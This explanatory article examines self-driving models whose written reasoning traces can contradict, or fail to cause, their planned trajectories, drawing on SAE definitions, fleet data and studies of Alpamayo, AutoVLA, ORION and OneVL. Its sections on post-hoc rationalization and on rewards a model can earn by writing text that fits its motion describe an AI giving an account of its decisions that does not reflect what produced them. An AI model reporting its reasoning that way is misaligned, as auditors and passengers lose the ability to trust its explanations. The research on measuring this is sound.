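# Driverless vehicles that act against their stated reasoning: safety assurance and responsibility as driver

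## What is a driverless system, and in what sense does it state what it will do?

A driverless vehicle is a road vehicle whose own hardware and software do all of the driving, so that nobody, on board or at a distance, has to steer, brake or watch the road. These vehicles now carry paying passengers in more than a dozen American cities. Their software takes in data from cameras, and often from radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light), and repeatedly computes a trajectory, which is a planned path over the next few seconds, given as positions and times. Some recent driving software also produces a sentence or short paragraph about the scene and the maneuver the vehicle is about to make. The text and the trajectory are separate outputs and can contradict each other, so the text may not explain the vehicle's decision, even though it reads like a driver's account of one. This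 possible mismatch affects how engineers show that a vehicle is safe, and who is responsible when it hits somebody.

### Levels, limits and remote helpers

Engineers and regulators mostly take their vocabulary from the *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), published by SAE International, an association of vehicle and aerospace engineers. The taxonomy sorts driving automation into six levels based on the "dynamic driving task", which is everything a driver does in real time to operate a vehicle in traffic: steering, changing speed, watching for and responding to objects and events, planning maneuvers, and using lights, horn and signals. The task does not include choosing the destination.

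| Level | SAE's name | Steering and speed | Watching and responding | Taking over when something fails | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | Person | Person | Person | Not applicable |
| 1 | Driver assistance | Person and system share | Person | Person | Limited |
| 2 | Partial driving automation | System | Person | Person | Limited |
| 3 | Conditional driving automation | System | System | Person, on request | Limited |
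| 4 | High driving automation | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5 | Full driving automation | System | System | System | Unlimited |

The important distinction is between Levels 2 and 3. A Level 2 system steers and brakes, but a person must supervise it at all times. In everyday speech these systems are also called "driver assistance", which is SAE's label for Level 1. From Level 3 upward, the system does the whole driving task while it is on, and SAE calls it an automated driving system (ADS). A Level 3 system still needs a person who can take over within seconds of a request. At Level 4, which includes robotaxis without a human driver, the people on board are passengers and may sleep.

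A level describes a system's design, so poor performance does not change it. Someone who negligently stops watching the road while a Level 2 feature steers is still the driver in SAE's scheme. The manufacturer assigns the level, and SAE International notes that observation alone is not enough to determine it. Two cars could drive identically but have different levels because one maker expects a person to be watching and the other does not. Tesla's robotaxis run without drivers in several cities, while its customers' cars still need supervision. According to UA.News' *Tesla names timeline for unsupervised FSD launch in the US* (2026), the company hopes to lift that requirement in the second quarter of 2027, but only inside its robotaxi zones. SAE also describes its levels as technical rather than legal, so they do not decide who counts as the driver in court.

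Makers build each robotaxi's ADS for a limited set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions, called its operational design domain (ODD). The most visible part of the ODD is a boundary on a map, which changes often. Tesla's zone in Austin, Texas, grew from roughly 20 square miles when public rides began in June 2025 to 690 by December 2, 2026, according to Teslarati's *Tesla expands Austin Robotaxi geofence to include major suburbs* (2026). In *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*, Lambert (2026) reported that Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, was adding nearly 250 square miles across five service areas within a single week in October. The ODD can also cover rain, fog and faded lane lines. These conditions can change during a trip, and SAE leaves it to the ADS to determine when a change means it can no longer continue.

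When a Level 4 system cannot carry on, it has to bring the vehicle to a minimal risk condition without human help, which SAE defines as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash. On a freeway, the vehicle may leave the traffic lanes before stopping, but a stop in its current path can also qualify, so "minimal" is relative. Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride* (2026) describes a malfunction in Wuhan, China, that left at least 100 robotaxis standing in the middle of the road, where they blocked traffic whether or not their stops met SAE's definition.

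A person elsewhere may also help, and SAE distinguishes two ways of doing so. In remote assistance, the person supplies information or advice while the ADS keeps driving. In SAE's example, a vehicle stops for an object that appears too large to drive over, and a remote assistant sees through the cameras that it is an empty bag and instructs the vehicle to proceed. In remote driving, the person steers, brakes and accelerates in real time, and SAE does not count this as driving automation. The two look alike from the sidewalk because the driver's seat is empty in both. Engadget's *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (2026) reports that some Tesla rides that appeared unsupervised earlier in 2026 had connections to remote human drivers.

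### What counts as a statement

A vehicle "states" what it will do only in the loose sense that a person can read some record or signal as a description of its future behavior. At least four kinds of record or signal can be read this way, and they differ greatly in how directly they relate to the vehicle's motion.

The newest form of statement is the reasoning trace, also called chain of thought or chain of causation, which is the text a driving model writes about the scene and its intended maneuver. These models are often vision-language-action (VLA) models, neural networks that take in camera images and text and produce both text and a planned motion. *LLM Info*, NVIDIA's page on its Alpamayo driving models, presents the trace as an explanation of why the model chose a maneuver, which makes its decisions "inspectable and auditable". NVIDIA researchers are more guarded in *Beyond Textual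 Chain-of-Thought* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 171 papers on reasoning in driving models. It says that written traces are easy to read and to compare with traffic rules, but that their main weakness is the link to action, because words describe geometry and motion only indirectly. Some models narrow this gap a little by naming a maneuver from a fixed vocabulary. Alpamayo 2 Super, a large model that NVIDIA offers for development work, can output labels such as "yield", "change lanes" and "stop" alongside its trajectory, and these are easier to compare with the trajectory than a paragraph is.

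Older driving software consists of separate modules and produces a different kind of record. A conventional planner might list the objects it has detected, score several candidate paths, and log the one it selects with a tag such as STOP. The next module usually reads that tag and computes the braking from it, so there is much less doubt that the tag affected the motion, even if the log rests on a mistaken detection. Robotaxi companies have since moved toward large learned models, though not always completely. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a model that passes information between its parts in learned numerical codes. The model also produces explicit representations of objects and road features, which the company uses to check the model's output.

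Turn indicators, brake lights and the horn are statements to people outside the vehicle. SAE counts signaling as part of the driving task, so a wrong signal is a driving error even if the vehicle then follows a safe path. A pedestrian may step off the curb because of an indicator, before the vehicle does anything else.

Finally, the maker publishes claims about what the system will do. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes a separate onboard safety system that checks every trajectory the driving model proposes against physical constraints and traffic laws. Such a claim covers a whole fleet over months or years, and people rely on it when they decide whether to get in. The SAE level also belongs in this category because the manufacturer assigns it.

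### Three failures and an invented example

In an invented example, a robotaxi with no human driver approaches a crosswalk and logs "Stop for the pedestrian in the crosswalk", but its planned trajectory continues through at 25 mph. At that speed the vehicle covers about 11 meters a second, so planned positions half a second apart are five to six meters from each other all the way through the crosswalk. If the trajectory matched the logged sentence, those gaps would shrink to zero before the crosswalk.

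This is a mismatch, because the trajectory contradicts the reasoning trace. It lacks reasoning-action consistency, which holds when the trajectory carries out the maneuver that the trace names. Anyone who has both outputs can spot the mismatch without knowing how the model works, but cannot tell from them alone which output is wrong. For example, if the "pedestrian" is a picture on the side of a parked bus, the error was in the trace and not in the driving.

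The same robotaxi could brake to a stop, as its sentence says, even though the part of the network that computes the trajectory was responding to the brake lights of a car ahead and would have produced the same stop without the sentence. The trace would then be consistent with the trajectory but not faithful, because it would not reflect what actually produced the trajectory. Tang and colleagues call this post-hoc rationalization and treat it as the core risk of traces that describe a scene and justify a decision, since the text may look like reasoning even when a separate planner produced the action. An unfaithful trace is harder to find than a mismatch between sentence and path because nothing in the log looks wrong. It also gives false confidence that the robotaxi will stop at the next crosswalk, where there may be no car ahead.

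If the maker of the invented robotaxi has announced that its vehicles yield to pedestrians in crosswalks, and over a year they repeatedly fail to, the maker has broken its promise whatever the logs contain. Real fleets have fallen short in comparable ways. Engadget lists a Waymo recall after several of its taxis drove into flooded streets, another over driving into closed roads and construction zones, and a recall of more than a hundred vehicles by Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, because they failed to identify smoke. The closed-road incidents fit poorly with Waymo's account of a system that checks every trajectory against traffic law, although they do not show whether that system missed the error or lacked the information to catch it. A fleet can still do better than human drivers on average while failing to behave as its maker said it would. The same article cites a finding by the Insurance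 Institute for Highway Safety that Waymo's vehicles had roughly 65 percent fewer crashes than human drivers in 2025.

### Where driverless services run, and which systems write reasons

Waymo runs the largest American robotaxi service. It opened to the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa at the start of September 2026, which brought it to 14 cities, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026). *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) analyzes state data showing that Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California alone that month, or about 51,000 a day. Nearly half of the miles were driven without a passenger, so the ride count considerably understates the cars' exposure to other road users.

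Tesla's service is younger and smaller. It runs without a monitor in the car in Austin, Dallas, Houston, Miami, Orlando and Tampa, according to Teslarati's *Tesla crosses major Unsupervised Self-Driving milestone* (2026); in the San Francisco Bay Area, California's permit rules require one. UA.News reported that the fleet had covered nearly two million miles without driver supervision by the end of September, compared with Waymo's total of more than 200 million. The fleet now includes the Cybercab, a two-seater with no steering wheel or pedals, so nobody inside could take over the driving. It began carrying the public in Austin in September and in Dallas on November 19, according to Teslarati's *Tesla Cybercab without steering wheel and pedals expands public rides to Dallas* (2026).

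The production cars with the clearest public link to written reasoning are driver-assistance cars, which have someone at the wheel. The Chinese carmaker Li Auto released a VLA "driver model" to customers in August 2025, according to 42HOW's *How Is LI Auto Revolutionizing EV Safety with VLA and AES?* (2025). Dolphin Research describes the model as reasoning through a chain of thought in language, for instance to determine that the car must move right to reach a ramp. Li Auto released an update in January 2026, which Gasgoo's *Li Auto OTA 8.2 Update Released, Enhanced VLA Driver Model Launches* lists under driver assistance.

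It is less clear whether the Mercedes-Benz CLA sedan writes out its reasons. SlashGear's *Nvidia Claims New AI Tech Brings 'Humanlike Thinking' To Self-Driving Cars* (2026) named the CLA as the first car to deploy Alpamayo, at Level 2. But when NVIDIA announced Alpamayo that same month, it described the models as large "teachers" that developers would use to train smaller ones, not as software to run in the vehicle. Both reports could be true if the CLA runs a smaller model trained this way, but that model might not write out reasons as the larger one does.

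NVIDIA has since built a model, Alpamayo 2 Edge, to run on the vehicle itself. *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (November 2026) reports that the model has 2 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) and takes 160 to 190 milliseconds to turn a camera image into a trajectory on an automotive computer. This is a release for developers, not a deployment on the road. To save computation, the model generates reasoning only when needed, so much routine driving would produce no reasoning to compare with the vehicle's motion.

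There is even less public evidence for robotaxis. Waymo uses a vision-language model, a network that interprets images and text together, but describes its contribution as high-level "hints" and calls such models too slow for real-time control. A diagram in *ML at Waymo* (Tsui, 2026) lists "rationales" and text among the outputs of the company's underlying model, but it is unclear whether the cars generate or store any of it. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* discusses EMMA, a driving model that Waymo built on Google's Gemini and published as research, but the fleet does not run on it. The invented robotaxi therefore combines a driverless service with a written trace. Both exist, but there is no good public evidence that any company yet runs them together.

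Tesla might come closest, though the reports are hard to interpret. Its head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, said that part of a planned "reasoning" feature had already shipped in version 14.2 of the company's driving software, according to Teslarati's *Tesla AI Head says future FSD feature has already partially shipped*. That part may not produce readable text. According to Sawyer Merritt's secondhand summary of a Tesla talk, engineers can ask the model in ordinary language why it made a decision, but side outputs of this sort do not drive the car. If the summary is accurate, an answer could match the car's motion perfectly without having helped produce it.

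## How does a car that writes out its reasons turn them into motion?

Conventional driving software is a chain of separate modules. *A Survey on Vision Language Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) traces this design back to the vehicles of the DARPA Urban Challenge, a driverless race that the US military's research agency held in 2007. Perception software detected objects, localization software worked out the vehicle's position, prediction software estimated where other road users would go, planning software chose a path, and control software converted that path into steering and braking. Engineers designed what each program passed to the next, including the STOP tag that triggers braking. Zhou, Cai and colleagues argue in *AutoVLA* (2025) that this design lets errors build up along the chain and prevents engineers from optimizing it as a whole.

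A VLA model replaces most of the chain with one network, or a few closely joined ones. It works on tokens, small units that can stand for part of a word, a patch of a camera image or a short stretch of motion. Like a chatbot, it produces its text one token at a time, and each new token depends on everything before it. The STOP interface is gone, so any link between the word "stop" and braking is one the network learned from examples.

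That connection is hard to learn, because similar words do not mean similar maneuvers. Tang and colleagues point out that a trash bin and a stalled car are described in very different words, yet a driver avoids both in the same way. Conversely, "nudge left" and "nudge right" differ by one word, but in a narrow street only one may be safe.

### Why developers want the text

A moving car has little time to write out its reasons. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), the paper that introduced the company's Alpamayo driving models, reports that the system takes 99 milliseconds to produce a plan, including 70 to write a 40-token reasoning trace. Without the text, it takes 29 milliseconds. AutoVLA, a research model from the University of California, Los Angeles, averaged about 10.5 seconds with reasoning and 1.1 seconds without.

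Developers accept this drawback partly because they hope reasoning will help in rare situations. Wagner, Taş and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving*, note that ordinary driving offers little to reason about, with going straight and making regular turns accounting for about 90 percent of the maneuvers in nuScenes, a standard research dataset. But general knowledge learned from language might help when there is a road closure or an accident.

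*Alpamayo-R1* offers some evidence that writing out reasons improves a car's driving. NVIDIA trained a small model in three ways and measured how far the best of its six predicted paths was from the path a human driver took over the next six seconds. On difficult scenes, the average error was 0.99 meters after training on trajectories alone, 0.93 when the model also learned to name its maneuvers, and 0.87 when it learned to write out full reasons. Roughly half of the gain therefore came from naming the maneuver alone. On more ordinary scenes, the total gain was only 0.04 meters. In 75 difficult simulated scenarios, reasoning reduced the share in which the car left the road from 17 to 11 percent. The share with close encounters with other road users fell from 4 to 3 percent, which is well within the margin of error.

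The other motives concern people who need to understand the car. NVIDIA's *Which autonomous driving models can explain their decisions in natural language* (2026) argues that without explanations, developers have no clear rationale for a maneuver, which makes safety audits and validation harder. It also argues that written reasons build trust. *Alpamayo-R1* adds that software could check the text while the car is driving.

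These purposes make different demands on the text. A model may drive better simply because it practiced writing reasons during training, and Tang and colleagues suggest that text may be most useful as this kind of practice. An engineer who reads a trace to find out why a car swerved needs the trace to reflect what actually caused the swerve.

### The text step and the trajectory step

Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) describe these models with two probability distributions in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, a study from the Korean university KAIST. The model's input, x, consists of the camera images, the car's recent motion, and any supplied text, such as a navigation instruction. The model first draws a text c from p(c | x), the probability of each possible text given the input. It then draws a trajectory a from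 p(a | c, x), the probability of each possible path given the text and the input.

The trajectory does not have to follow from the text, although the notation makes it look that way, because the input x is still available when the model computes the trajectory. Mathematically, p(a | c, x) can equal p(a | x) for every text c. In that case the text has no influence on the trajectory, as with the invented robotaxi that would have stopped even without its sentence.

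Text and motion can agree often even when the text has no effect on the motion. Suppose that at a certain crosswalk a model writes "stop" in 90 percent of runs and "go" in the rest, and that its trajectory step brakes to a stop in 95 percent of runs regardless of the text. The two outputs then agree in 86 percent of runs (0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05). To detect this, a researcher has to change the text while keeping the images fixed and check whether the path changes, as Manalu and colleagues did.

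The same account suggests that mismatches are likely where the car has more than one reasonable path. If a truck blocks the lane and there is room on both sides, p(a | x) may give substantial probability to passing on either side. A model whose motion depends only weakly on its text can then write "nudge right" and sample a path to the left. On an empty straight road, almost every sampled path goes straight ahead, so the weak dependence would not show.

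The car's recent motion is another common source for the text and the trajectory. In *Reasoning-aware Speculative Decoding for Efficient Vision-Language-Action Models in Autonomous Driving*, Dinh, Khan and Salim (2026) found that most tokens in Alpamayo-style traces are routine continuations of what the car was already doing, and that only a small fraction need fresh visual evidence. They used this to speed up the text step about fourfold, with a quick drafting network that relies more on past motion and less on the images. Much of a trace may therefore match the trajectory merely because both continue the last two seconds of driving.

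### Four ways to connect them

AutoVLA links text and motion most closely, because it produces both in a single sequence. It takes four recent frames from each of three cameras, the car's speed and acceleration, and an instruction such as "Turn Left". It describes the scene, identifies the important objects, estimates what they will do and names a maneuver. It then produces ten motion tokens. Each represents half a second of movement and comes from a list of 2,048 short movements that the researchers extracted from recorded driving. The software looks up the change in position and heading for each token and joins these changes into a five-second path.

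The motion can diverge from the text as soon as the model starts producing motion tokens. After writing "stop", the model should select shorter and shorter movements, but full-speed movements are still on the list, and only learned probabilities make them unlikely. Each motion token depends on the ones before it, so a path that begins at constant speed may well continue that way. AutoVLA also has a fast mode that replaces the reasoning with a stock phrase.

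NVIDIA's Alpamayo models use one network to write the reasons and another to compute the motion. In Alpamayo 1.5, a language model with 8.2 billion parameters processes the images and the car's past motion and writes a single sentence, such as "Nudge to the left to increase clearance from the construction cones." A separate decoder with 2.3 billion parameters reads the intermediate results the language model stored while processing the images, the past motion and the sentence, and outputs 64 pairs of acceleration and curvature values, a tenth of a second apart. A simple model of vehicle movement converts these into positions.

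The decoder uses flow matching, which is related to the diffusion methods used in image generators. In training, it receives a mixture of a human driver's recorded controls u and random noise ε, t·u + (1 − t)·ε, and learns to predict the direction from the noise to the recording, u − ε. When the car drives, the decoder starts with noise and moves it in the predicted direction in five or ten small steps to produce a smooth set of controls.

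The decoder can produce a path that departs from the language model's sentence, because it also receives the visual features. In NVIDIA's example, one camera image becomes 160 tokens, while a whole reasoning trace takes about 40. These counts do not measure how much weight the decoder gives to each. NVIDIA also prevents the decoder's training errors from adjusting the language model, so the language model gets no correction from the decoder when a path departs from the sentence.

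*ORION* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system, also called ORION, with a bottleneck between its language model and its planner. The system compresses the camera images and a memory of earlier frames into a few hundred tokens. The language model then answers questions about the scene, the recent past and the right action. Its last output is a "planning token" s, a list of numbers meant to summarize everything before it, and the planner receives only s. In the notation above, the system draws s from p(s | c, x) and then the trajectory from p(a | s), so the text can affect the motion only through its effect on s.

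The written answer may have little influence on the planning token s, which also draws on the scene and the history. The answer can therefore be "decelerate" while s encodes constant speed. ORION's training pulls s toward the recorded trajectory and teaches the written answers separately, and no part of it compares the answers with the path. When Fu and colleagues left out the training on written answers altogether, ORION's driving score in simulation was 74.1, compared with 77.7 for the full system. Learning to write answers improved the driving, but ORION achieved most of its score without it.

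Fu and colleagues also built a version in which the language model wrote the trajectory as plain text, which seems to tie motion to language as closely as possible. That version scored 42.2. AutoVLA's developers ran a similar comparison on a different benchmark, where their model scored 71.3 with coordinates written as text and 80.5 with motion tokens. Language models are poor at precise geometry, so developers who want better driving have good reason to represent motion in something other than text.

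OneVL goes furthest in this direction. *Xiaomi OneVL* (2026), by the Embodied Intelligence Team at Xiaomi, the Chinese electronics company and carmaker, describes the model. It computes the internal values of a few fixed "latent" tokens in one pass, four for visual and two for language information, and then produces the trajectory. These tokens replace the written trace, so the model writes no reasons in normal driving. A side decoder can turn the values at the language tokens into text on request, which the team proposes for debugging and safety audits.

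In this design, the text does not affect the motion. At best, both reflect the same latent values. The side decoder also receives the current image, so it could write a plausible sentence about a pedestrian from the image alone, even if the latent values behind the trajectory contained nothing about her. An auditor would have trouble telling whether this had happened. But OneVL is faster and, on the team's tests, slightly better. On one benchmark it scored 88.8 and took 4.5 seconds, while a comparable model that wrote out its reasons scored 88.3 and took 6.6 seconds. A version of OneVL with a simpler output stage took 0.24 seconds. *GeoVLDrive* (2026) lists OneVL among several driving models that replace written reasoning with numerical states.

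### Training the two to agree

Developers begin with supervised training, in which the model learns from recorded scenes to reproduce a written explanation and the path a human driver took. For AutoVLA, a larger model wrote the explanations afterward, with the driver's maneuver supplied as a hint. Human checkers accepted 88.8 percent of a random sample of 3,000 explanations. For Alpamayo, people and large AI models identified possible causes in the two seconds before the maneuver, then looked at the next six seconds to establish what the driver did. This keeps later events out of the explanation, but the explanation still doesn't come from the driver.

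Such examples teach the model to pair an explanation with a matching path. They do little to teach it whether to follow its own text or the images when the two conflict, because they never conflict in a good training example. *Alpamayo-R1* acknowledges that supervised training does not explicitly enforce agreement between text and path, and shows two failures. In one, the model's text describes stopping at a stop sign and then accelerating, but the planned path halts partway and never resumes. In the other, the text describes following the vehicle ahead, but the path drifts into another lane.

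NVIDIA's remedy is reinforcement learning. The model produces several text-and-trajectory pairs for a scene, a scoring program grades them, and training makes pairs with above-average scores more likely. Part of the score rewards agreement between the text and the trajectory. To check this, a program converts the trajectory into simple actions such as "gentle decelerate" or "steer left", extracts the intended maneuver from the text, and compares the two using fixed rules. The pair gets 1 if both speed and steering match, and 0 if either doesn't or if the program cannot identify a maneuver in the text.

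*Alpamayo-R1* reports what happened when NVIDIA added rewards one at a time to a model with half a billion parameters:

| Training | Quality of reasons (0–5) | Agreement (0–1) | Average distance from human path | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 3.1 | 0.62 | 2.12 m | 6.9% |
| + reward for good reasons | 4.5 | 0.53 | 2.19 m | 5.8% |
| + reward for agreement | 4.5 | 0.85 | 1.92 m | 6.2% |
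| + reward for safe motion | 4.4 | 0.83 | 1.94 m | 3.7% |

The second row is the most worrying because rewarding good reasons alone improved the text but reduced its agreement with the motion. A developer who judged the model only by its explanations would have thought it was improving. Rewarding agreement as well fixed this, but a score of 0.85 means roughly one pair in seven still failed the check that training rewarded. Close encounters fell substantially only when NVIDIA also penalized unsafe motion.

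In AutoVLA's reinforcement learning, the reward is a driving score minus a penalty for long reasoning. Training with this reward improved the driving and cut the average running time by two-thirds. However, the reward doesn't measure whether the reasoning matches the path, so a trace that contradicts the path goes unpenalized as long as the path is good and the trace is short.

Even the Alpamayo reward cannot establish faithfulness. A model can earn it by changing its motion to fit the text, or by learning to write text that fits the motion it would have produced anyway. The rules also check only the maneuver, so "brake for the cyclist" and "brake for the red light" both pass if the car brakes. A separate AI grader compares the stated cause with the reference explanation in the dataset, not with what happened inside the network. In addition, reinforcement learning is applied to the language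 model's motion tokens, but the flow-matching decoder produces the path the car drives. Better agreement between the text and the tokens therefore affects the car's path only to the extent that the decoder picks it up from the features it shares with the language model.

According to Manalu and colleagues, the model NVIDIA released as Alpamayo-R1 received only supervised training, so the gains in the table do not apply to the model that outside researchers can download and test. Its successor, Alpamayo 1.5, has the same architecture and did go through reinforcement learning, but Wagner and colleagues still found that its text and motion frequently disagreed.

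## How often do the stated and the driven maneuver disagree, and which is right?

In published tests, the maneuver a model writes down differs from the one its trajectory carries out in 7 to 97 percent of scenes, depending on the model and the definition of agreement. Models that drive better do not reliably agree with their own text more often. When researchers rewrote the text but kept the camera images the same, some models' trajectories changed with the text and others hardly changed. A model's rate of agreement is a poor predictor of whether changing its text will change its trajectory.

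### Counting disagreements

In the broadest count, Wagner and colleagues ran ten models on 400 test scenes from southwest Germany, most chosen because they were unusual: road closures, accidents, construction zones, snow, night driving, and overtaking at more than 100 km/h. Each model produced text and a five-second path. The researchers split the five seconds into the first three and the last two, and compared the text with the path on one speed action and one steering action in each part, giving four comparisons per scene.

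The software labels the path using fixed thresholds. Below 60 km/h, for example, an average deceleration of more than 0.6 m/s² counts as "decelerate slightly", and 2.5 m/s² or more as "decelerate strongly". To label the text, the software uses a small language model to convert the words into a list of numbers, then picks the action whose list is most similar. A scene is "fully coherent" only if all four pairs match.

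| Model | Fully coherent scenes | Driving score of its own path (0–10) | Driving score of its stated actions | Disagreements in which the stated actions scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 29% | 3.13 | 3.90 | 86% |
| OneVL | 39% | 3.91 | 4.42 | 80% |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 16% | 4.69 | 4.30 | 46% |
| Alpamayo 2 | 14% | 5.06 | 4.69 | 38% |
| Cosmos-Reason2 | 50% | 3.65 | 4.01 | 76% |
| Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 | 44% | 4.40 | 4.55 | 68% |
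| Molmo2-ER | 3% | 2.15 | 3.49 | 80% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 39% | 4.05 | 4.10 | 61% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 33% | 4.18 | 4.31 | 68% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30% | 3.57 | 3.89 | 85% |

The top four are driving models, the next three are models for robots, and the last three are general-purpose models. Alpamayo 2 planned better than any of the others but was fully coherent in only 14 percent of scenes. That figure is low partly because a scene fails if there is even one mismatch among its four actions; 56 percent of the model's individual actions matched. Counting the software's second-best reading of the text as well raises the share of matching actions to 67 percent, so near misses explain perhaps a quarter of the mismatches.

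The comparison between models is less secure than it looks in the table. Wagner and colleagues told the general-purpose and robot models to write one of ten permitted commands in each of four slots, whereas the driving models wrote in their usual style. Alpamayo's sentence about nudging left past the construction cones, for example, doesn't mention speed. Because the software always picks the closest label, it will still assign one for speed, and can then record a contradiction of something the model never wrote. The software did well when the researchers tested it on reworded commands (0.95 out of 1 on average across English, Spanish and Chinese), but a reworded "slow down slightly" is easier to label than a free-form sentence that omits part of the maneuver.

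Cosmos-Reason2's 50 percent needs a caveat too. Some models copied the car's past positions into their answer, and the researchers replaced those positions with a straight path at constant speed. This was common with Cosmos-Reason2, so part of its coherence may come from text like "maintain speed, steer straight" paired with a path it did not plan.

Steering has a further problem, because the label depends on where the path ends relative to the car's initial heading. At 100 km/h, a car covers 83 meters in three seconds. On a bend with a radius of five kilometers, which looks almost straight, following the lane moves the car about 0.7 meters to the side (83² ÷ 10,000). At that speed, a sideways shift of 0.6 meters or more counts as "steer left" or "steer right", so a model that writes "keep lane" and keeps its lane perfectly can fail the comparison. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026), which studies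 the same comparison as a live monitor, attributes this difficulty to the text usually describing motion relative to the scene, while the trajectory is only a list of coordinates.

Stated changes in speed are easier to check because they don't depend on whether the road bends. Mayumu, Deng and Mukala (2026), in *Is VLA Reasoning Faithful?*, ran Alpamayo-R1 three times on each of 100 clips from NVIDIA's driving data. Their program searched the text for keywords and applied a physical test to each claim. For example, a stop passed only if the planned speed ended below 0.5 m/s. The planned path failed this test in 37.9 percent of the runs that announced a stop. In some of these runs the car may have been braking to a stop that the path was too short to show, since the path covers only 6.4 seconds and a car braking gently from 30 mph, at 1.5 m/s², needs about nine. A longer path would show how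 often the car announced a stop and then drove on, which is the failure that matters at a crosswalk.

Mayumu and colleagues also report an average consistency of 48.3 percent, with 53.3 percent of runs scoring low. These figures are hard to reconcile with their more detailed results. Every maneuver they list separately scores above the average (62 percent for stopping, 69 for slowing, 100 for nudging and for keeping the lane), and they count 78 mismatches, although about 160 runs scored low. Runs in which the program found no claim it could check may explain the difference.

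### When text and path disagree, which is better?

To compare the two outputs, Wagner and colleagues converted each model's four stated actions into a second path using a kinematic model, a simple set of equations for how a car moves. They scored both paths on the same scale, with 0 for a crash, 4 for safe driving that ignores the navigation instruction, 7 for the right maneuver at the wrong speed, and 10 for a path like the expert driver's.

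The stated actions scored higher than the driven ones for eight of the ten models, although the gains for GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.6 Flash are no bigger than the variation between runs. Wagner and colleagues conclude from this that most of these models reason well about what to do but fail to turn that reasoning into motion. This is plausible for general-purpose models, because they have to write coordinates as text, and language models do that badly.

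Almost any orderly path might also have beaten the ones these models produced. AutoVLA's own paths were on average 22 meters from the expert's, compared with 9 meters for paths built from its stated actions. The kinematic model also had an advantage because the researchers tuned it on 500 scenes from the same German recordings, while the ten models had no training on them. The result is therefore good evidence that the paths were poor, but weaker evidence that the reasoning was good.

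For the two Alpamayo models, the result is the opposite. Executing their stated actions lowered their scores, and when the two disagreed, Alpamayo 2's stated action scored higher than its driven path only 38 percent of the time. The coarseness of the four actions cannot fully explain this, because actions taken from the expert's own driving and put through the same equations scored 5.93, higher than every model in the table. Alpamayo 2's stated actions scored 4.69, so they were often wrong, or the software often misread them. The problem with bends would also contribute, since "keep lane" becomes "steer straight" and the kinematic car leaves the road's curve.

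Neither output is consistently right across models. On these scenes, replacing the path with the stated maneuver whenever the two disagreed would usually have helped AutoVLA and usually have harmed Alpamayo 2, the best driver of the ten.

### What happens when researchers rewrite the text

Manalu and colleagues tested whether the text influences the path by editing the text of four models and having each compute a new path from the edited version, with the same images and random seed. They deleted the text, replaced it with meaningless filler, swapped in a decision from another scene, had a language model rewrite the decision into a different one (for example, "nudge left" into "nudge right"), or contradicted it with a stock sentence.

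A network may react to any change of wording, even one that leaves the meaning alone. The researchers therefore also paraphrased each text and subtracted the effect of the paraphrase:

Δ = d(edited text) − d(paraphrased text)

Here d is the distance between the new path and the one the model computed from its own unedited text, averaged along the path. For scale, they also measured how far the path moved when they blanked the cameras. The table shows each edit's effect as a percentage of that distance.

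| Model and dataset | Text deleted | Filler | Decision from another scene | Decision rewritten | Stock contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 19 | 17 | 1 | 8 | 1 |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 26 | 17 | 4 | 10 | 1 |
| ORION, DriveLM | 7 | 8 | 1 | −1 | 4 |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 7 | 1 | 2 | 15 | 3 |
| Alpamayo 1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0 | 3 | 14 | 19 | 18 |

Deleting the text affects AutoVLA and ORION more than most changes to its meaning do. In Alpamayo 1.5, deleting the sentence makes no difference, but all three changes of meaning move the path. Alpamayo-R1, which has the same architecture but no reinforcement learning, responds clearly to only one of the three, so reinforcement learning may have strengthened the connection between the sentence and the path.

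Changing the meaning of the stated reasoning had at most 19 percent of the effect of blanking the cameras, which Manalu and colleagues interpret as weak coupling between reasoning and driving. But blanking the cameras is a demanding comparison because it removes nearly everything the car knows about the road. Rewriting Alpamayo 1.5's decision moved its path by an extra 0.64 meters on average and its endpoint by 2.1 meters, which is enough to matter on a street with parked cars on both sides.

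### Agreement without influence

The same study shows that agreement can be misleading. For scenes in which a model's text committed to left or right, Manalu and colleagues checked whether the path ended on that side. On DriveLM, a set of scenes from nuScenes, AutoVLA followed its stated direction in 187 of 202 scenes, and the endpoints for "left" and "right" were typically seven meters apart. An auditor who saw only this result would think AutoVLA's text was a reliable account of its driving.

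Yet rewriting AutoVLA's decision on the same dataset moved the endpoint of its path by only 0.39 meters on average. The comparison is loose, since some rewrites changed the speed and most scenes involved no turn, but the endpoint should have moved much farther if the word "left" caused the left turn. The text and the path probably agree because AutoVLA receives an instruction such as "Turn Left" along with the images. Both can follow that instruction without depending much on each other.

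OneVL is an even clearer case. In Germany, it was the most coherent of the four driving models, at 39 percent, although a side decoder writes its text and that text cannot affect its path.

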